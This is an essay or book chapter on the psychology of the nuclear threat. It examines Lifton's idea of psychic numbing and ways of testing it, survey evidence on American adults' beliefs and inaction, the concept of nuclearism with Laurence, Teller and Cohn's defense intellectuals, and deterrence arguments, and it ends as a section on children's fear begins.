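The third premise is the most doubtful. In an interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* page, Lifton said that from the moment of Hiroshima there was a collective sense that the bomb could end the world. He may be right, but Helen can know that nuclear war might end the world, and say so if asked, without feeling any pressure from that thought that she needs to defend against.

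Dan was more cautious about this step in *Psychic Numbing in Inner City Adolescents Referred for Special Education Assessment*, a later dissertation that Lifton supervised. Dan looked for numbing in 90 adolescents who lived in public housing projects and 26 who did not. These subjects had not lived through a bombing either, but Dan assumed that life in the inner city was itself an extreme event. Lifton's argument about the general public requires only that people know an extreme event is possible.

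### The people who built the weapons

Lifton also applied the idea to professionals. Surgeons and rescue workers have to put aside some feeling to do their work. In a passage that The New York Review of Books reprints, Lifton accepted this as necessary but warned that technical skill could become a way of not feeling what the work does to people. His extreme example was the Nazi doctors who experimented on prisoners or selected them for death. He thought something similar, though less direct, had happened among those who created, tested and planned to use nuclear weapons. In his view, they kept out any emotional sense of what the weapons do by concentrating on the technical problem and believing their cause required it. He did not think numbing alone explained their commitment, and his later work on nuclearism, an emotional and political dependence on the weapons, deals with the rest.

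People who work on nuclear weapons are in one way better evidence for numbing than the general public. Someone who calculates blast damage for a living thinks about nuclear war every working day, so inattention can't explain their composure. But a weapons designer may be calm for reasons other than numbing, such as believing that his work prevents a war or having got used to the figures.

The reviewer of *Death in Life* suggested instead that researchers choose a certain kind of work because they are already numb, rather than going numb in order to do it. The same could be true of weapons designers. Interviews with people already in the job can't show which came first, so a study would have to measure how designers felt before they were hired and again some years later. If Lifton is right, they should have felt more at the start.

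### Can the idea be wrong?

Under Lifton's theory, the bomb can explain Helen's sleep in the autumn of 1983 whether she sleeps badly or well, because sleeping well can be taken as a sign of numbness. Nothing Helen reports could count against a theory used in this way. The reviewer had already noticed this problem in Lifton's treatment of the survivors, where the analyst can say "aha" whether or not a patient mentions something. The reviewer still accepted that the survivors' minds worked this way, and predicted that more than half of Lifton's students at Yale would turn out to be "explosion-affected" although they hardly talked about it. The reviewer did propose to examine the students' dreams, which would have provided some evidence besides their silence.

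Lifton's definition of numbing makes the difficulty worse. In a 2022 discussion with Carroll about the war in Ukraine and nuclear complacency, he defined it as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". This covers both a serious loss of the capacity to feel and a normal disinclination to feel something unpleasant. If that disinclination is enough, almost anyone who would rather talk about something else counts as numb.

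Losing a feeling also differs from never having had it. The survivors had been terrified, or would have been if they had not closed themselves off in time. Many Americans may never have felt much about nuclear war, and if so, they didn't need a defense to keep it peripheral. Alvarez considered the kind of awareness Lifton described central to the twentieth century, yet admitted that this sense of disaster was "mercifully peripheral to the lives most of us lead".

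The best reply is that numbing takes effort, which should be visible in how people behave. Suppose Helen's neighbor keeps bringing up the missiles in Germany. If Helen is inattentive, she will put up with this for about as long as she would a story about a flood in another country. If she is numb, she should change the subject or leave the room sooner than she does with other grim topics, and she may not be able to explain why.

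Numbing and inattention also predict different responses to new information. If Helen is only inattentive, more facts should worry her. If she is numb, she should barely react to them until something gets past her defenses, and then feel far more than that last fact would justify. Kubo had described much the same reaction in survivors. It would be good evidence for Lifton's idea if people who had never experienced a bombing avoided the subject and then reacted in this sudden way, while responding normally to other distant disasters.

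The limited evidence comes mostly from incidents that either numbing or inattention could explain. On 9 November 1965 the power failed across the northeastern United States, and many people concluded that a nuclear war had started. *From Activism to Apathy* mentions this as a sign that the fear had survived subconsciously while people seldom discussed the subject. But after a decade of sirens and school drills, these people could have thought of nuclear war as soon as the lights went out without ever having suppressed a fear of it. The article calls the evidence on subconscious nuclear fear fragmentary. The reactions of Lifton's lecture audiences are no more conclusive, because someone who had never thought much about Hiroshima could also be overwhelmed on first hearing about it in detail. Surveys can't distinguish numbing from inattention either.

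Grossmark (1990), in *Psychological Responses to Nuclear War*, tested the idea by randomly assigning students at two New York colleges to read one of five versions of an abstract poem. The versions differed only in the title, which was repeated in the text. The titles were "Nuclear War", "War", "Death", "Car Crash" and, for the control group, "Thoughts on life". To look for numbing, Grossmark tested the students' memory of the poem and counted how often they answered with a question mark when asked about their mood.

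All four groups with a grim title showed more numbing on the memory test than the control group. Reading about a car crash was enough to produce the effect, so it was not specific to nuclear weapons. Students who had read about nuclear war were less sure of their mood than those who had read about death or a car crash, but surer than those who had read about war or about life in general. Grossmark concluded that the results did not clearly support Lifton and that the concept needed refining.

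A defender of Lifton could object that reading a poem is a poor substitute for living with the threat for years. And if everyone is already numb, the control group is numb too, so comparing it with the others will reveal little. That is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it also shows how hard it is to test a claim about everybody. Lifton described a change that survivors remembered and symptoms that clinicians could recognize, but the case for numbing in the general public still depends on finding the avoidance and sudden return of feeling that numbing should produce.

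### Lifton's last statements

Lifton kept to the idea for the rest of his life. He told Carroll that authorities often encourage numbing because they don't want people to be too aware of the danger. In the Columbia interview he added that people would have tended toward numbing even without official efforts to reduce their fear. If so, the civil defense publicity of the 1950s reinforced a tendency people already had.

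Lifton hoped people would feel enough fear to act against the weapons, but not so much that it overwhelmed them. The Federal Civil Defense Administration had aimed for a similar level of fear, though it wanted people to prepare for a war and Lifton wanted them to prevent one. Neither explained how to keep a whole population at that level.

Lifton also told Carroll that nuclear complacency is "never as great as it may appear", and that awareness of the danger can return quickly. It did return quickly at several points in the Cold War, but that could also happen if people had just been inattentive and started paying attention when the news got worse. Lifton told his Columbia interviewer that the public could no longer be in "pure denial", because some part of the mind recognizes that a nuclear holocaust is possible. This raises the earlier difficulty again, because an outsider can't observe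 that recognition.

Crawford and Evangelista recorded the *Daedalus* conversation at Lifton's home in Massachusetts on 4 September 2024. Lifton died exactly a year later, shortly before the conversation appeared in the fall 2025 issue. In *War Begets War* he applies the term numbing to traumatized veterans. When Evangelista asked him why people now neglected the nuclear danger, he said that the mind seems to have one general area for apocalyptic dangers, and that people in a study he had done with Charles Strozier spoke of climate change and nuclear war almost in the same sentence. He did not mention numbing in that answer. He also suggested that "imagery of extinction" might be part of the reason nobody had used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. The imagery could have had that effect only if it still moved some people despite their numbing.

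In the Columbia interview, Lifton explained neglect more simply, saying that later generations can lose information about the danger and its history. He wanted each generation to hear the stories of the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the Cuban missile crisis. Retelling these stories is an obvious remedy for people who had never heard much about the subject, but it would help people who had shut it out only if the stories got past their defenses.

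## What adults believed, felt and did

Lifton thought that most people had shut off their feelings about nuclear war. Surveys record only what people are willing to say, but they do establish the facts to be explained. By the early 1980s most Americans expected to die if a nuclear war came, and many thought one would. Yet few said they worried about it often, and very few did anything to prevent it. Fiske documented this mismatch in her 1986 review and found it less puzzling than many of her colleagues did.

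### Ruined cities with few people in them

In the early 1980s Fiske and two colleagues telephoned people in Pittsburgh and asked what they imagined when they thought of a nuclear war. "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up," one person answered. Another said, "Death. Buildings on fire. Screaming. Wondering what to do." Vague answers like the first were more typical, and the descriptions contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete. People also said more about wrecked buildings, dust and barren land than about the dead and injured, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering. Fiske wondered whether people gave vague answers because they were being interviewed by telephone. Some therapists heard vivid, detailed images from their patients, but people who choose a therapist known as a peace activist are not typical of the public.

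These images hardly changed in thirty years. Stephen Withey, who surveyed Americans about civil defense for the University of Michigan, collected similar ones in 1954. But people became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. About 40% rated their own chance of survival as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did by 1983. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, and people talked to interviewers about morale, food shortages and broken railways after an attack. Thirty years later, most people doubted they would live to face such problems. Fiske suggests that they had come to think the Soviet Union was ahead in the arms race and that nobody could keep a nuclear war limited. The weapons had also become far more powerful and numerous, so people had good reason to be more pessimistic.

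Opinion was much more divided on whether a war would happen. In a 1983 Gallup poll, roughly a quarter of Americans called nuclear war within ten years very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. The rest called it very likely or had no opinion. Withey's respondents had been gloomier, on average putting the chance of another world war at fifty-fifty, and they overwhelmingly assumed it would be nuclear. Fiske was struck by how little these beliefs varied with age, sex, race, education, income or politics.

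### Afraid when asked

When interviewers asked which emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people named fear, terror, worry and sadness, but most said they seldom thought about it.

Gallup had already found a similar mixture in the early 1960s, when it asked Americans whether their fears about nuclear war or fallout had affected their outlook on life or their plans. About 30% said they felt a general dread or fear. Gallup worded the question as if everyone had such fears, so 30% may be somewhat high.

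People expressed themselves most clearly on policy. In one survey 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, with about equal support among men and women, old and young, rich and poor. Most did not want the United States to freeze its weapons alone. People still thought it had been right to bomb Japan, but they no longer accepted the use of nuclear weapons. Men and older people were somewhat more willing to see them used. Fiske counts policy preferences as feelings, which is a loose use of the word, because people can tell a pollster they favor a freeze with little effort or emotion.

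Most people went no further than that, and did not write to Congress or a newspaper, join or support an antinuclear group, or sign a petition.

Fear of nuclear war may have affected adults' behavior in ways other than activism, including how they saved. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* uses telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to compare people's fear of nuclear war with their saving. Those who expressed more fear that a war was likely were less likely to be saving. This makes some sense, since people who doubt they will live to retire have less reason to save for it. But the surveys compared different people at about the same time, so it is also possible that people who were short of money were gloomier about everything, including war.

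### One chance in three

On average, the people in the Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three. Most Americans thought they would not survive one. Multiplying the two gives the chance of dying in a nuclear war:

chance of dying = chance of war × chance of dying if war comes ≈ 1/3 × 1 ≈ 1/3

Allowing a one-in-ten chance of survival only lowers the implied chance of dying in a nuclear war to 30%. Tyler and McGraw's survey in Chicago, where the average estimate of the chance of war was one in two, gives a figure close to a half. Fiske pointed out that a cancer diagnosis with odds like these would considerably upset most people, which is why she compared the average citizen to her unusually calm friend.

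The comparison makes the calm look stranger than it was, because the risk of war was spread over a lifetime. Suppose Helen, the bookkeeper outside Pittsburgh, expects to live another forty years and thinks the risk is the same in each of them. If *h* is the chance of war in one year, her chance of getting through all forty is (1 − *h*)^40. Setting this equal to two-thirds gives an *h* of about 1%. A cancer that kills a third of its patients within five years carries a risk of about 8% a year, and the appointments, symptoms and decisions it brings keep it in mind.

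Still, a 1% annual risk was about fifty times an American's risk of dying in a road accident at the time, and people worried about that smaller risk when their children drove home at night.

The average can also mislead, because it would be one in three whether everyone said "one in three" or two-thirds said "never" and the rest said "certainly". Gallup's spread of answers suggests that opinion was more divided than a single figure implies. Some people who said "fifty-fifty" may only have meant that they had no idea. So there may have been few Americans who believed they had a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear war and were indifferent to it.

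### Thinking it won't happen

Much of the public had little reason to worry because they thought a nuclear war was unlikely. About half of Gallup's respondents said a war in the next ten years was fairly or very unlikely. But some people thought a war was likely and were calm anyway.

Hamilton and colleagues at Colorado State University grouped people by their general stance toward the nuclear threat and compared how the groups felt. Fiske reported preliminary results and described five of the types. Kause and colleagues refer to nine types in Hamilton's later work.

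| Type | View of nuclear war | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticist | Basic human goodness will prevent it | Little thought, worry or anxiety |
| Hedonist | It is likely, so enjoy life now | Strong personal impact, but only moderate worry and anxiety |
| Altruistic fatalist | It is quite possible and nobody can prevent it, so do some good in the meantime | Little personal impact or anxiety |
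| Deterrentist | It is moderately likely, and a strong arsenal can prevent it | Some worry and anxiety |
| Disarmist | Disarmament is the way to prevent it | The most thought, worry and anxiety |

The romanticist is calm because he thinks war unlikely, but the altruistic fatalist is calm too, and he thinks war quite possible. The survivalists studied by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw also rated nuclear war as relatively probable but did not say they were worried, presumably because they expected to survive it. These people gave similar answers about worry for very different reasons, so the public's calm probably had no single cause.

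### Hiding the fear, or not having it

People may have been more frightened than they admitted. Women sometimes reported more nuclear anxiety than men, and college students reported more than their parents. Fiske suspected that these differences came partly from what each group felt was acceptable to admit. A middle-aged man in 1983, for example, might have hidden his fear from a telephone interviewer.

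But many people in the same surveys admitted to fear and terror. Someone ashamed of being afraid would be more likely to deny the fear altogether than to admit it and understate how often he felt it. Reluctance to admit fear may explain part of the gap between men and women, but it probably doesn't explain why both said they seldom thought about the subject.

People's readiness to report fear also seems to count against the idea of psychic numbing. A numb person should have trouble feeling afraid when someone brings up nuclear war, and most people apparently had no trouble. Lifton could still argue that people's images of nuclear war show numbing, since a mind protecting itself might well picture ruined buildings and leave out the burned people. Antinuclear activists did have more concrete images of bodies and screaming than other people. But they also thought about nuclear war more, and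 people tend to fill in the details of an event they keep thinking about. A fair test would compare how people describe nuclear war with how they describe something like an earthquake in Chile, which most people would probably also describe in rather general terms.

Some evidence suggests that denial mattered. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a set of studies from the University of Connecticut, includes a statistical model in which denial and people's sense of power over political events both directly affected what they intended to do. In an experiment from the same work, frightening people made women more active on the issue and men less active. The men's reaction is consistent with the idea that fear triggers a defense, but that idea alone doesn't explain why the women became more active.

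Findings of denial or numbing depend on what a questionnaire counts as either. Kause and colleagues describe a scale that measures denial by overly optimistic views of people's capacity to deal with the weapons. Hamilton's romanticist would score high on it whether he was refusing to face the danger or thought well of humanity. Another study measured numbing by asking people whether they considered nuclear war a critical issue, tried to learn about it, and discussed their feelings about it or blocked them. Only the blocking is specific to numbing, since an inattentive person could answer the other questions the same way.

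The psychologist Michael Newcomb, who devised the Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire, found that nuclear anxiety was associated with low self-esteem, drug use, nonconforming attitudes, and feeling vulnerable and poorly supported by others. Fiske was careful about this result because the bomb may have made people vulnerable, or people who already felt vulnerable may have worried about it more. In either case, the result doesn't fit the idea that a well-adjusted minority faced the truth while the numb majority suffered for avoiding it. A defender of Lifton could reply that the majority felt better because they had numbed themselves.

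### Nothing to be done

Activists were surprisingly ordinary. According to Fiske, their opinions on nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than the public's. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, which meant several minutes a day, and in believing they could help prevent it. They also had friends and relatives who approved of their activism.

Tyler and McGraw found that activists blamed governments for creating the danger but held citizens responsible for preventing a war. Activists also tended to feel in control of their own lives. The survivalists thought historical forces were responsible, which left little for citizens or governments to do. Although they were digging shelters, they also felt little control over their lives in general.

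These are correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way. Someone who joins a group and helps win a local vote may come away with a stronger sense of efficacy. Even so, a low sense of efficacy explains the lack of action better than emotions do. Most people already favored a freeze and found nuclear war frightening, but they didn't think a letter to Congress would make any difference.

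Low efficacy explains the lack of worry less directly, since people can worry a great deal about things they can't control. In *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, Fuld and Nevin (1988) suggest that when nothing a person does seems to change the outcome, she has little reason to learn to tell a real threat from a false one. Suppose Helen reads that talks in Geneva have broken down. If she were deciding whether to canvass for a candidate that evening, she would want to know how serious the breakdown was. But she will go to the lumber yard tomorrow whatever the answer, so she turns the page. Fuld and Nevin conclude that teaching people about the danger will achieve little unless it also gives them a sense of personal efficacy.

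*The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 67 women and 49 men, gives this some support. Participants' emotional responses were related to how likely they thought war was and to whether they believed citizens could make it less likely. But the participants were better educated than most Americans, and only six of the study's eleven hypotheses were even partly confirmed.

Fiske argued that doing nothing was not irrational if people were right about their own powerlessness. Whether it was irrational depends on whose lives they were counting. Suppose a movement of ten million people could cut the chance of war by ten percentage points. Each member's average share of that reduction is one in a hundred million. If Helen thinks only of herself and her son, this isn't worth an evening of her time. If she counts all of the roughly 230 million Americans whom such a war might kill,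 her share is about two lives saved on average, which is worth many evenings. But this calculation assumes that the movement would work, and Fiske thought that no survey could settle whether citizens' action would help to prevent a war.

### One more political issue

Fiske (1987) concluded in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* that Americans' reactions to nuclear war mostly matched their reactions to other political issues and were therefore "not at all surprising". She noted that most Americans paid little attention to politics and took no political action beyond voting, if they voted at all.

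Several findings support her. Antinuclear activists tended to be active on other issues too, so they may have been people who take part in politics generally rather than people especially sensitive to the bomb. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* found a similar pattern among students. Those who worried more about nuclear war also tended to be more interested in government, more confident that they could influence politics and more concerned about other social issues.

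Inattention and low efficacy explain most of what the surveys found, including why people were frightened when asked about nuclear war but otherwise seldom thought about it, and why they supported a freeze but did nothing to help bring it about. Numbing may still have been real in some people, but it isn't needed to explain the average answers. Fiske warned her colleagues about false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's attitudes. Psychiatrists who were very worried about nuclear war may have found it hard to believe that other people weren't, and so concluded that those people were suppressing their fear.

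It is still odd that people treated their own possible deaths as a political issue. Part of the reason may be how they heard about the danger. Helen heard about missiles on the news, between the budget and the weather, and would have had to make a special effort to think of them as something that might kill her.

Fiske ended her review by advising activists to keep the nuclear issue in public view and to pair any frightening message with an action that ordinary people could take and would believe could work.

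### Few later tests

Later research has done little to decide between these explanations. Most of the 256 articles that Kause and colleagues mapped appeared either around the end of the Cold War or between 2020 and 2024. Only 57 reported on representative samples of the general population, and only eight measured feelings with a validated scale, meaning a questionnaire that researchers had already checked.

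Political scientists now do much of the research, and they mostly study when people would approve of using nuclear weapons. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, ran survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans and list psychic numbing among the things that increase support for nuclear strikes. In this research the term means insensitivity to the deaths a strike would cause, so a person could be numb in that sense and still be very frightened of being bombed. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found that Americans who knew more about nuclear weapons, or found the subject more salient, were less willing to support their use. That fits the earlier finding that most people already disliked the idea and that attention strengthens existing feelings.

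People seem more alarmed in some recent polls than in those of the 1980s. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, 37% thought it unlikely, and most worried about experiencing one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Abanoub Riad and colleagues surveyed almost 600 university students in the Czech Republic, and about 40% said the possibility of nuclear war made them feel depressed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, Riad's team had to adapt questions from the Cold War because they could find no tested questionnaire. People who say they are worried when a pollster raises the subject may still seldom think about it, like Fiske's respondents.

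Researchers have studied activists even less. Kause and colleagues found only nine articles about them, so the comparison between activists and non-activists, which best explains why most people did nothing, still relies mainly on a few surveys from the early 1980s.

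## Nuclearism, or faith in the weapons themselves

Most Americans surveyed in the early 1980s disliked nuclear weapons and expected to die if anyone used them. But some people, often those closest to the weapons, found them reassuring or even thrilling. Lifton and Falk called this attachment nuclearism. Other critics of the arms race later used the word for almost any support for nuclear weapons, which made it easy to treat a disagreement about policy as an illness.

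### What counts as nuclearism

*Indefensible Weapons*, by Lifton and Falk, defines nuclearism as "psychological, political and military dependence on nuclear weapons", together with an embrace of the weapons as the answer to many human problems, including security (quoted in Peoples 2016, *Redemption and Nutopia*). Lifton and Falk thought it ironic that people looked to the weapons for security. In Lifton's half of the book, security means feeling safe, and the central fact of the nuclear age is that nobody is safe. Falk's half deals with governments. According to a review of the book, he argues that American leaders treated nuclear superiority as a practical asset, and that the secrecy that came with it weakened democracy at home.

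Suppose Helen, the bookkeeper outside Pittsburgh, thinks the missiles have kept her son out of a war with the Soviet Union. She wishes nobody had invented them and would give up most of them under a treaty she trusted. Her employer is proud of the missiles, thinks they could have won the war in Vietnam, and wants more of them whether the Russians build or disarm. Only the employer fits the definition of nuclearism, though both would tell a pollster that nuclear weapons keep the peace.

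Later writers often dropped this distinction. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Nuclearism and Its Spread to Asia* says a key element of nuclearism is the belief that the weapons keep the peace and are a necessary evil. That would make Helen a nuclearist. Himal Southasian's *Nuclearism, genocidal mentality and psychic numbing* calls nuclearism an individual pathology and claims the people involved usually have deep fears of impotence.

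Lifton stretched the term too. In the conversation he and colleagues published in 2025, he applied it to the thinking of Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who argued for having neither too many weapons nor too few. Nye may have been wrong about deterrence, but someone who asks how many weapons are enough doesn't obviously have faith in them.

### Seven illusions

Lifton thought people needed certain illusions to depend on the weapons. Connery (1983), in a review of *Indefensible Weapons*, reports that Lifton traced these illusions to a feeling of helplessness that people refuse to face. *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (Lifton, 1987) repeats the earlier book's list of seven illusions. If Lifton was right about their source, each one should protect the believer from a particular part of that helplessness.

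| Illusion | What the believer assumes | What it would spare him |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and control | A nuclear war can stay limited | Dread that the first bomb will lead to all the others |
| Foreknowledge | Knowing what to expect will help | Bewilderment at something almost nobody has lived through |
| Preparation | Evacuation plans and the like will work | The sense that there is nothing to do beforehand |
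| Protection | A shelter will save his life | Fear of his own death |
| Stoic behavior | People will help one another and not worry unduly about radiation | Fear of falling apart, or of what his neighbors might do |
| Recovery | Somebody will rebuild the cities | Grief for what would be gone for good |
| Rationality | The plans for building up weapons and fighting with them make sense | Suspicion that nobody is really in control |

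Some of these beliefs are true in some circumstances, as the research on fallout shelters and disasters showed. Recovery from a large attack is less plausible. *Psychological Consequences of Disaster* points out that victims of earlier disasters could count on help from an undamaged world outside. After a nuclear war, radiation would delay rescuers, communications would probably be down, and most people would be trying to stay alive.

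A comforting belief can also be true, and a person can hold it for reasons other than comfort. An engineer may trust a fallout shelter because he has calculated the radiation dose inside it. To show that he is under an illusion, Lifton would have to find a mistake in the calculation, or show that the engineer would still trust the shelter after someone found one.

By 1987, Lifton thought that most Americans were giving up these illusions, but that President Reagan's missile defense plan had replaced them with a single "grand illusion" of complete protection.

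### Laurence and Teller

In 1945 the War Department borrowed Laurence, a science reporter at The New York Times, to cover the atomic bomb project in secret. He was the only reporter at the first test, and he later watched the bombing of Nagasaki from the air. He wrote about the bomb as if it were alive. Carol Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) quotes his book *Dawn over Zero*, where he called the boom of the first test "the first cry of a new-born world" and described the Nagasaki bomb as becoming a living thing during its assembly. Cohn also quotes the telegram "It's a boy," which the physicist Edward Teller sent to announce the successful hydrogen bomb test of 1952.

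These metaphors are weak evidence of nuclearism, since people who have worked on anything for years may call it their baby. Laurence's account of a later test is more revealing because it describes how his feelings changed. In 1956 he watched a hydrogen bomb explode over the Pacific in the Cherokee test. In the description that Undark (2017) quotes, he thought of what the bomb would do to New York or Moscow, and felt as if he were having a nightmare with his eyes open. As he kept watching, he began to think of the cloud as "a protective umbrella that will forever shield mankind everywhere". He found the thought more and more reassuring over the following years.

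Laurence felt too much as he watched the cloud to be called numb, and what had terrified him came to comfort him. His account includes the usual argument for deterrence, which is reasonable but doesn't justify "forever" or "everywhere".

Teller had pushed for the hydrogen bomb when other physicists opposed it. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, Teller (1962) complains that Americans were so frightened by their own power at Hiroshima that they lost their "sense of proportion". He says they imagined that an all-out war would wipe out mankind and that abolishing the weapons would make the world stable again. He thought peace depended on being willing to think about war carefully and in detail. He also hoped that science could conquer misery, and he promoted peaceful uses of nuclear explosives, including a plan to blast a harbor in Alaska. His belief that nuclear explosives could both prevent wars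 and do useful work comes close to Lifton and Falk's definition of nuclearism, in which the weapons are a solution to many human problems.

Lifton described Teller more harshly in 2024, as someone who had learned from Hiroshima that the United States should never stop making bigger weapons. The passage from Teller's book is easier to argue with than this description, because whether a war would kill everyone is a question of fact that scientists can study without knowing anything about Teller's feelings. Teller diagnosed his opponents much as Lifton diagnosed him, since he thought fear had distorted their judgment.

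Each side also accused the other of escaping from reality. A group of Harvard scholars wrote in *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983) that commitment to more drastic disarmament was a "form of atomic escapism". Lifton called their study scandalous and said it presented an intolerable situation as normal.

### A year among the strategists

Lifton explained how people could plan for nuclear war by what he called doubling. In his account, a strategist forms a second self for his work, which functions almost independently of the self he has at home. He still has a conscience, but applies it to the job, so he feels his duty is to the weapons and the country they defend. Lifton had developed the idea in his study of Nazi doctors, though he insisted he was not equating the strategists with them.

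Cohn studied such people directly and reached a less dramatic explanation. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government. Their calm discussion of nuclear war appalled and fascinated her, and she spent the next year at a university center for defense studies, attending lectures and interviewing students and analysts. In a shorter version of her article, she rejects insanity and evil as explanations. She liked many of the men and found them decent, funny and concerned.

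Cohn thought much of the answer lay in how they talked. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "surgically clean" strike was supposed to destroy enemy weapons without much other damage, although the government estimates she cited ranged from 2 million to 50 million dead. Sailors on Trident submarines called the missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm", and on a submarine tour an officer asked the visitors if they would like to pat a missile. Cohn also found a lot of sexual imagery, but warned against inferring any individual's motives from it.

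As Cohn learned the language, she became less afraid of nuclear war. The words were abstract, she explained, and mastering them felt a little like controlling the weapons. They also put the speaker in the position of someone who uses nuclear weapons, never that of a victim. She contrasted a description based on survivors' memories, of black, hairless figures screaming in the dust, with a general's remark about keeping communications working in a "nuclear environment". The general's vocabulary had no words for what the survivors saw.

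For a time she asked her questions in plain English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded. When she went back to jargon, they talked to her at length, but she found that she could no longer express her own concerns in a language that didn't include the word "peace".

Cohn's evidence that fear fades is mostly her own experience, and she measured nothing. But it helps with the old problem that weapons designers might have been numb before they were hired. Cohn was a critic and was frightened when she arrived, so in at least one case the fear faded after the work began.

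Her case also shows that a person can lose the fear without having faith in the weapons, since she still opposed the arms race when she wrote the article. The strategists' language doesn't make their conclusions wrong. Surgeons also use bland words for terrible things, and those words don't tell us whether an operation works.

### The case for deterrence

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, argued that nuclear weapons make war between their owners very unlikely because they make its cost so obvious. Before 1945 a leader could start a war expecting to win it quickly, and many who did so were wrong. A leader who attacks a nuclear power can hardly misjudge what losing his cities would mean. Nor does he have to be certain that the other side will retaliate. In the simplest version of the argument, he attacks only if

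value of the prize > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

If losing several cities is a thousand times as bad as the prize is good, a chance of retaliation above one in a thousand is enough to stop an attacker.

In "The Long Peace" (1986), the historian John Lewis Gaddis pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had gone more than forty years without fighting each other, despite repeated crises that might have started a war in an earlier age. He gave several reasons, including the simple division of power between two states and the reconnaissance satellites that let each watch the other. He also thought nuclear weapons had made both governments more cautious.

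The length of the peace is only modest evidence that nuclear weapons kept it. Suppose that without them, war between the superpowers had a 2% chance of breaking out each year. The chance of peace for the 41 years from 1945 to 1986 would then have been 0.98^41, or about 44%. So even if the weapons made war impossible, they made the peace only a little over twice as likely. Gaddis's better evidence is that the peace survived several crises, which is harder to attribute to luck.

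Doyle (2013), in *Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, writes that declassified documents show chance sometimes prevented a catastrophe, with no clear role for deterrence. In other cases, he argues, nuclear forces on alert seem to have caused the crisis. If so, deterrence shouldn't get full credit for the fact that we survived crises that wouldn't have happened without the weapons.

Deterrence could also make war less likely and still not be worth it. If nuclear weapons cut the chance of war from 2% a year to 0.2% but made war ten times as deadly, the expected number of deaths would be unchanged. Calling Waltz and Gaddis nuclearists doesn't help establish the real figures.

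Waltz also rejected much of what Lifton disliked. He thought that superiority was worth little once a country could retaliate, and he dismissed elaborate plans to fight and win a nuclear war. Falk would have kept some weapons for the time being. According to Connery, he thought ten or more might be enough for a strictly defensive purpose. Connery found that number simplistic and thought the book badly underestimated the Soviet threat. Even an arsenal that small would presumably protect a country by making others afraid to attack it.

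### A test for both sides

One way to tell a reasoned belief from faith is to ask what would change it. If a false alarm almost starts a war, an advocate of nuclear weapons should trust deterrence less. If a defense fails, he should stop counting on protection. If both countries agree to cut their arsenals and neither attacks, he should doubt that they needed the weapons they gave up.

The same events should be able to sway an opponent of deterrence. If safeguards catch a false alarm early, he has some reason to think they work. If a defense fails and the peace holds anyway, fear of retaliation may be preventing an attack. And if governments that believe in deterrence agree to give up weapons, they must depend on them less than he thought.

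Laurence does badly by this standard. The bomber crew at the Cherokee test mistook their target and dropped the bomb about four miles away from it. He may not have known that as he watched, but the miss was a poor reason to trust hydrogen bombs forever, and his confidence only grew. A failed defense might not have troubled him, because his umbrella was meant to deter an attack and didn't have to stop one. If the bombs offered permanent protection, as he believed, an arms agreement could not improve on it. He had first changed his mind after looking at the cloud for several minutes, which taught him nothing new about whether anyone would use the bomb.

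Lifton does somewhat better. His 1987 essay relied heavily on nuclear winter, the theory that dust and debris from a nuclear war would block the sun and kill plant life, and with it people. He called the theory a truth. In a note he acknowledged new findings that cast doubt on some of the earlier reports, but wrote that it didn't matter psychologically whether anyone could prove the theory, because it stood for the idea of a "nuclear end" and the other effects of a war were bad enough to justify that idea. Those effects were certainly terrible, but the theory had strengthened his case when it looked solid, and he didn't let the doubts weaken it. He did treat an accident as evidence when it supported his argument, taking the loss of the space shuttle in 1986 as a lesson in the fallibility of advanced technology.

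He was more open about the biggest evidence against him, which is that no one has used the weapons in war since Nagasaki. He raised it himself in 2024 and admitted that, with so much nuclearism around, one might have expected them to be used. He still thought peace movements and the imagery of extinction could have mattered more than deterrence. But a leader who doesn't fire because he pictures extinction is afraid of what would happen to his own country, and that fear is most of what Waltz meant by deterrence.

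## Studies of children's fear of nuclear war

Between 1961 and 1991, researchers asked tens of thousands of children how they felt about the possibility of nuclear war. The share who seemed afraid ranged from under a tenth to nearly all, and much of that variation comes from how researchers asked the question. Some psychologists and psychiatrists suspected that growing up under the threat was damaging children. The evidence for lasting damage is thin, and the best of it comes from a Finnish study that began when the Cold War was almost over.

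### New York before and after Cuba

In 1962 an informal group in New York called the Committee on Children tried to learn whether children would bring up the nuclear danger on their own. Its questionnaires, worded to avoid hinting at war or politics, asked children to imagine the world in about ten years, say how they would like it to be different, and make three wishes. *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964) reports the answers of 311 children aged 10 to 17. They wrote about flying cars, trips to the moon and cures for fatal diseases, and one child's forecast was "We be dead." Of the 311 children, 218 (70%) wrote about war or peace.

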